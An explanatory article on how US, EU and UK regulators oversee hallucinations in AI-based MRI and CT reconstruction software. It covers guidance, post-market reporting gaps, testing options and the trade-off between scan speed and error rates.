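In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It covers what manufacturers should include in 510(k) and other applications, according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). According to the FDA's announcement, the guidance also covers the design, development, deployment and maintenance of these devices.

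Xia and colleagues point out that the draft never uses the word "hallucination". The draft acknowledges that wrong outputs can make a device less reliable, and it recommends rigorous testing with measures such as the AUC. A manufacturer could follow this advice by running a reader study like the ones above and still not check for invented structure.

The final version has not been a high priority. The FDA sorts its planned guidance into an A-list, which it intends to publish during the year, and a B-list, which it works on as time allows (Fitzgerald, 2025). It put the final version on the B-list for fiscal 2026, so it made no firm commitment to publish it before that fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026. Even final guidance does not bind manufacturers.

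In December 2024, the FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI software, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

Retraining a reconstruction network can correct a known fault, for example by adding scans of a disease the network used to erase. It can also leave a hospital with a network that fails differently from the one it tested. A plan for updating reconstruction software should therefore repeat any hallucination test after each retraining, with lesions and thresholds fixed in advance.

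FDA scientists have gone further than the agency's guidance, with the sFRC patch test and an analysis of hallucinations in medical devices. However, the sFRC paper carries a disclaimer that it is not agency policy, so manufacturers can use the method to support an application but are not required to.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

Haller and colleagues report that most AI-accelerated MRI sequences fall into class IIa of the EU's medical device rules, one of the middle risk classes. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer before products in this class can carry the CE mark. The manufacturer must also evaluate clinical evidence and monitor the product after sale.

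AI products that need this kind of assessment also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties on training data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

Great Britain has its own rules but has continued to accept CE-marked devices, so a product can reach British hospitals on the basis of its European assessment. Since June 2025, Great Britain has also placed stricter duties on manufacturers to monitor devices after sale.

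These European and British laws regulate safety in general terms and do not prescribe a test for false anatomy. The AI Act's accuracy requirement could give regulators a reason to ask for one, but a manufacturer could try to meet the requirement with average scores such as SSIM, which barely change when an image contains a small false lesion.

### Why false structures rarely lead to a report

After clearing a product, the FDA relies largely on adverse event reports and on follow-up studies that it requires for some products. Xia and colleagues note that US rules do not require radiology departments to continuously monitor how their AI software performs.

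Adverse event reports work best for failures that people can see, such as a scanner that overheats. Before anyone can report a false lesion, a doctor has to discover that it is false, usually through another scan or a biopsy, and then suspect the software. Even a later scan may not expose the error, because a false lesion that is missing from it may look as if it has healed, and an erased lesion that reappears may look like new disease.

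Regulators may receive reports of only a small fraction of false findings. Suppose software creates a false finding in one scan in 1,000, or 1,000 in a million. If another test exposes 5% of them, doctors blame the software for half of those, and they report one in five of these, the regulator receives five reports. An estimate based only on those reports would be one false finding in 200,000 scans, which is 1/200 of the true rate.

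The American College of Radiology started the Assess-AI programme in response to the lack of monitoring. According to Xia and colleagues, its long-term goal is to influence legislation to make monitoring after deployment more robust. Diagnostic software is easier to monitor than reconstruction software because the radiologist's report provides an independent check. Reconstruction software changes the image the radiologist reports on. If the network adds a false lesion and the radiologist describes it, the report matches the image, so comparing the two does not reveal the error.

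A hospital can estimate how often the network hallucinates by collecting some reference scans of its own. If it scans 20,000 patients a year and also acquires a full scan for one in 100, it has 200 comparisons. If it found no hallucinations in a year, it could be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.5%. Five such years would lower the limit to 0.3%, but only if the manufacturer did not change the network during that time.

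Xia and colleagues want hospitals to document hallucinations and report them through the existing surveillance system. To be useful, these reports should include the software version, the acceleration factor or dose, and the raw data if the scanner still has them. Otherwise the manufacturer may not be able to reproduce the error, and nobody can tell whether it came from the network or from the scan.

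### Should regulators require a hallucination test?

The case for requiring tests with reference scans and inserted lesions is that they address weaknesses in the usual evidence. Phantom tests cannot predict errors in anatomy, quality ratings can rise while accuracy falls, and most reader studies are too small to find rare errors. Regulators could also use the test results to set limits. Xia and colleagues suggest a minimum dose for denoising software, so that manufacturers could not keep lowering the dose merely because the images still look clean.

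Researchers do not agree on what a hallucination is, so a manufacturer could choose the definition that suits its product. A regulator can address this without settling the terminology by requiring separate counts of invented structures, erased lesions and lesions that lost contrast, each with a stated minimum size. Experts would still disagree about some cases, so the regulator would also have to specify how many reviewers are needed and how they resolve disagreements.

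A prospective trial in which 3,000 patients each have two scans would be expensive and would take up the scanner time that the product is supposed to save. Simulated tests cost less because they can use stored raw data. The fastMRI brain test set alone contains 558 scans, and finding no errors in them would show an error rate below about 0.5%, provided the reviewers missed nothing. However, public scans may already be part of a product's training data, so a regulator would need a private collection. A sensible requirement would use simulation to find most of the errors and a smaller set of scans acquired with actual acceleration to check that the simulation is realistic.

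Haller and colleagues argue for less concern. They recall that radiologists had similar fears about compressed sensing, which is now standard, and think readers can often recognise a hallucination because its shape is odd or it appears on only one slice or type of image. The comparison with compressed sensing is fair, but readers may not recognise hallucinations so easily. The experts in the HalluGen experiment could not, although they did not have the other slices and sequences that a radiologist would normally consult.

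The most important objection is that delay also harms patients. Faster scans reduce waiting times, help people who cannot lie still for long, and leave less time for movement to spoil the image. Demand for MRI could grow greatly if countries introduce prostate screening. Ursprung and colleagues cite a Swedish trial in which 6.7% or 17.9% of invited men needed an MRI scan in the first round, depending on the blood-test threshold.

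The benefit varies between products. Haller and colleagues cite a study of 7,346 examinations in which one tool reduced scan time by up to 53% and the time patients spent in the scanner room by up to 41%. Another reduced scan time by up to 27% but made little difference to time in the room, so it would not have allowed the hospital to see many more patients.

Whether a faster protocol is worth using depends on its error rate. Suppose it lets a hospital scan 130 patients instead of 100, and 5% of patients have a disease that the scan can reveal. The 30 extra scans would find about 1.5 additional cases. If the software makes a harmful error in 1% of scans, it would harm about 1.3 of the 130 patients, which cancels most of the gain. At an error rate of 0.1%, the expected harm is 0.13 patients, and the faster protocol is clearly better. Manufacturers who defend their products by citing shorter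 waiting lists therefore need to know the hallucination rate, as do their critics.
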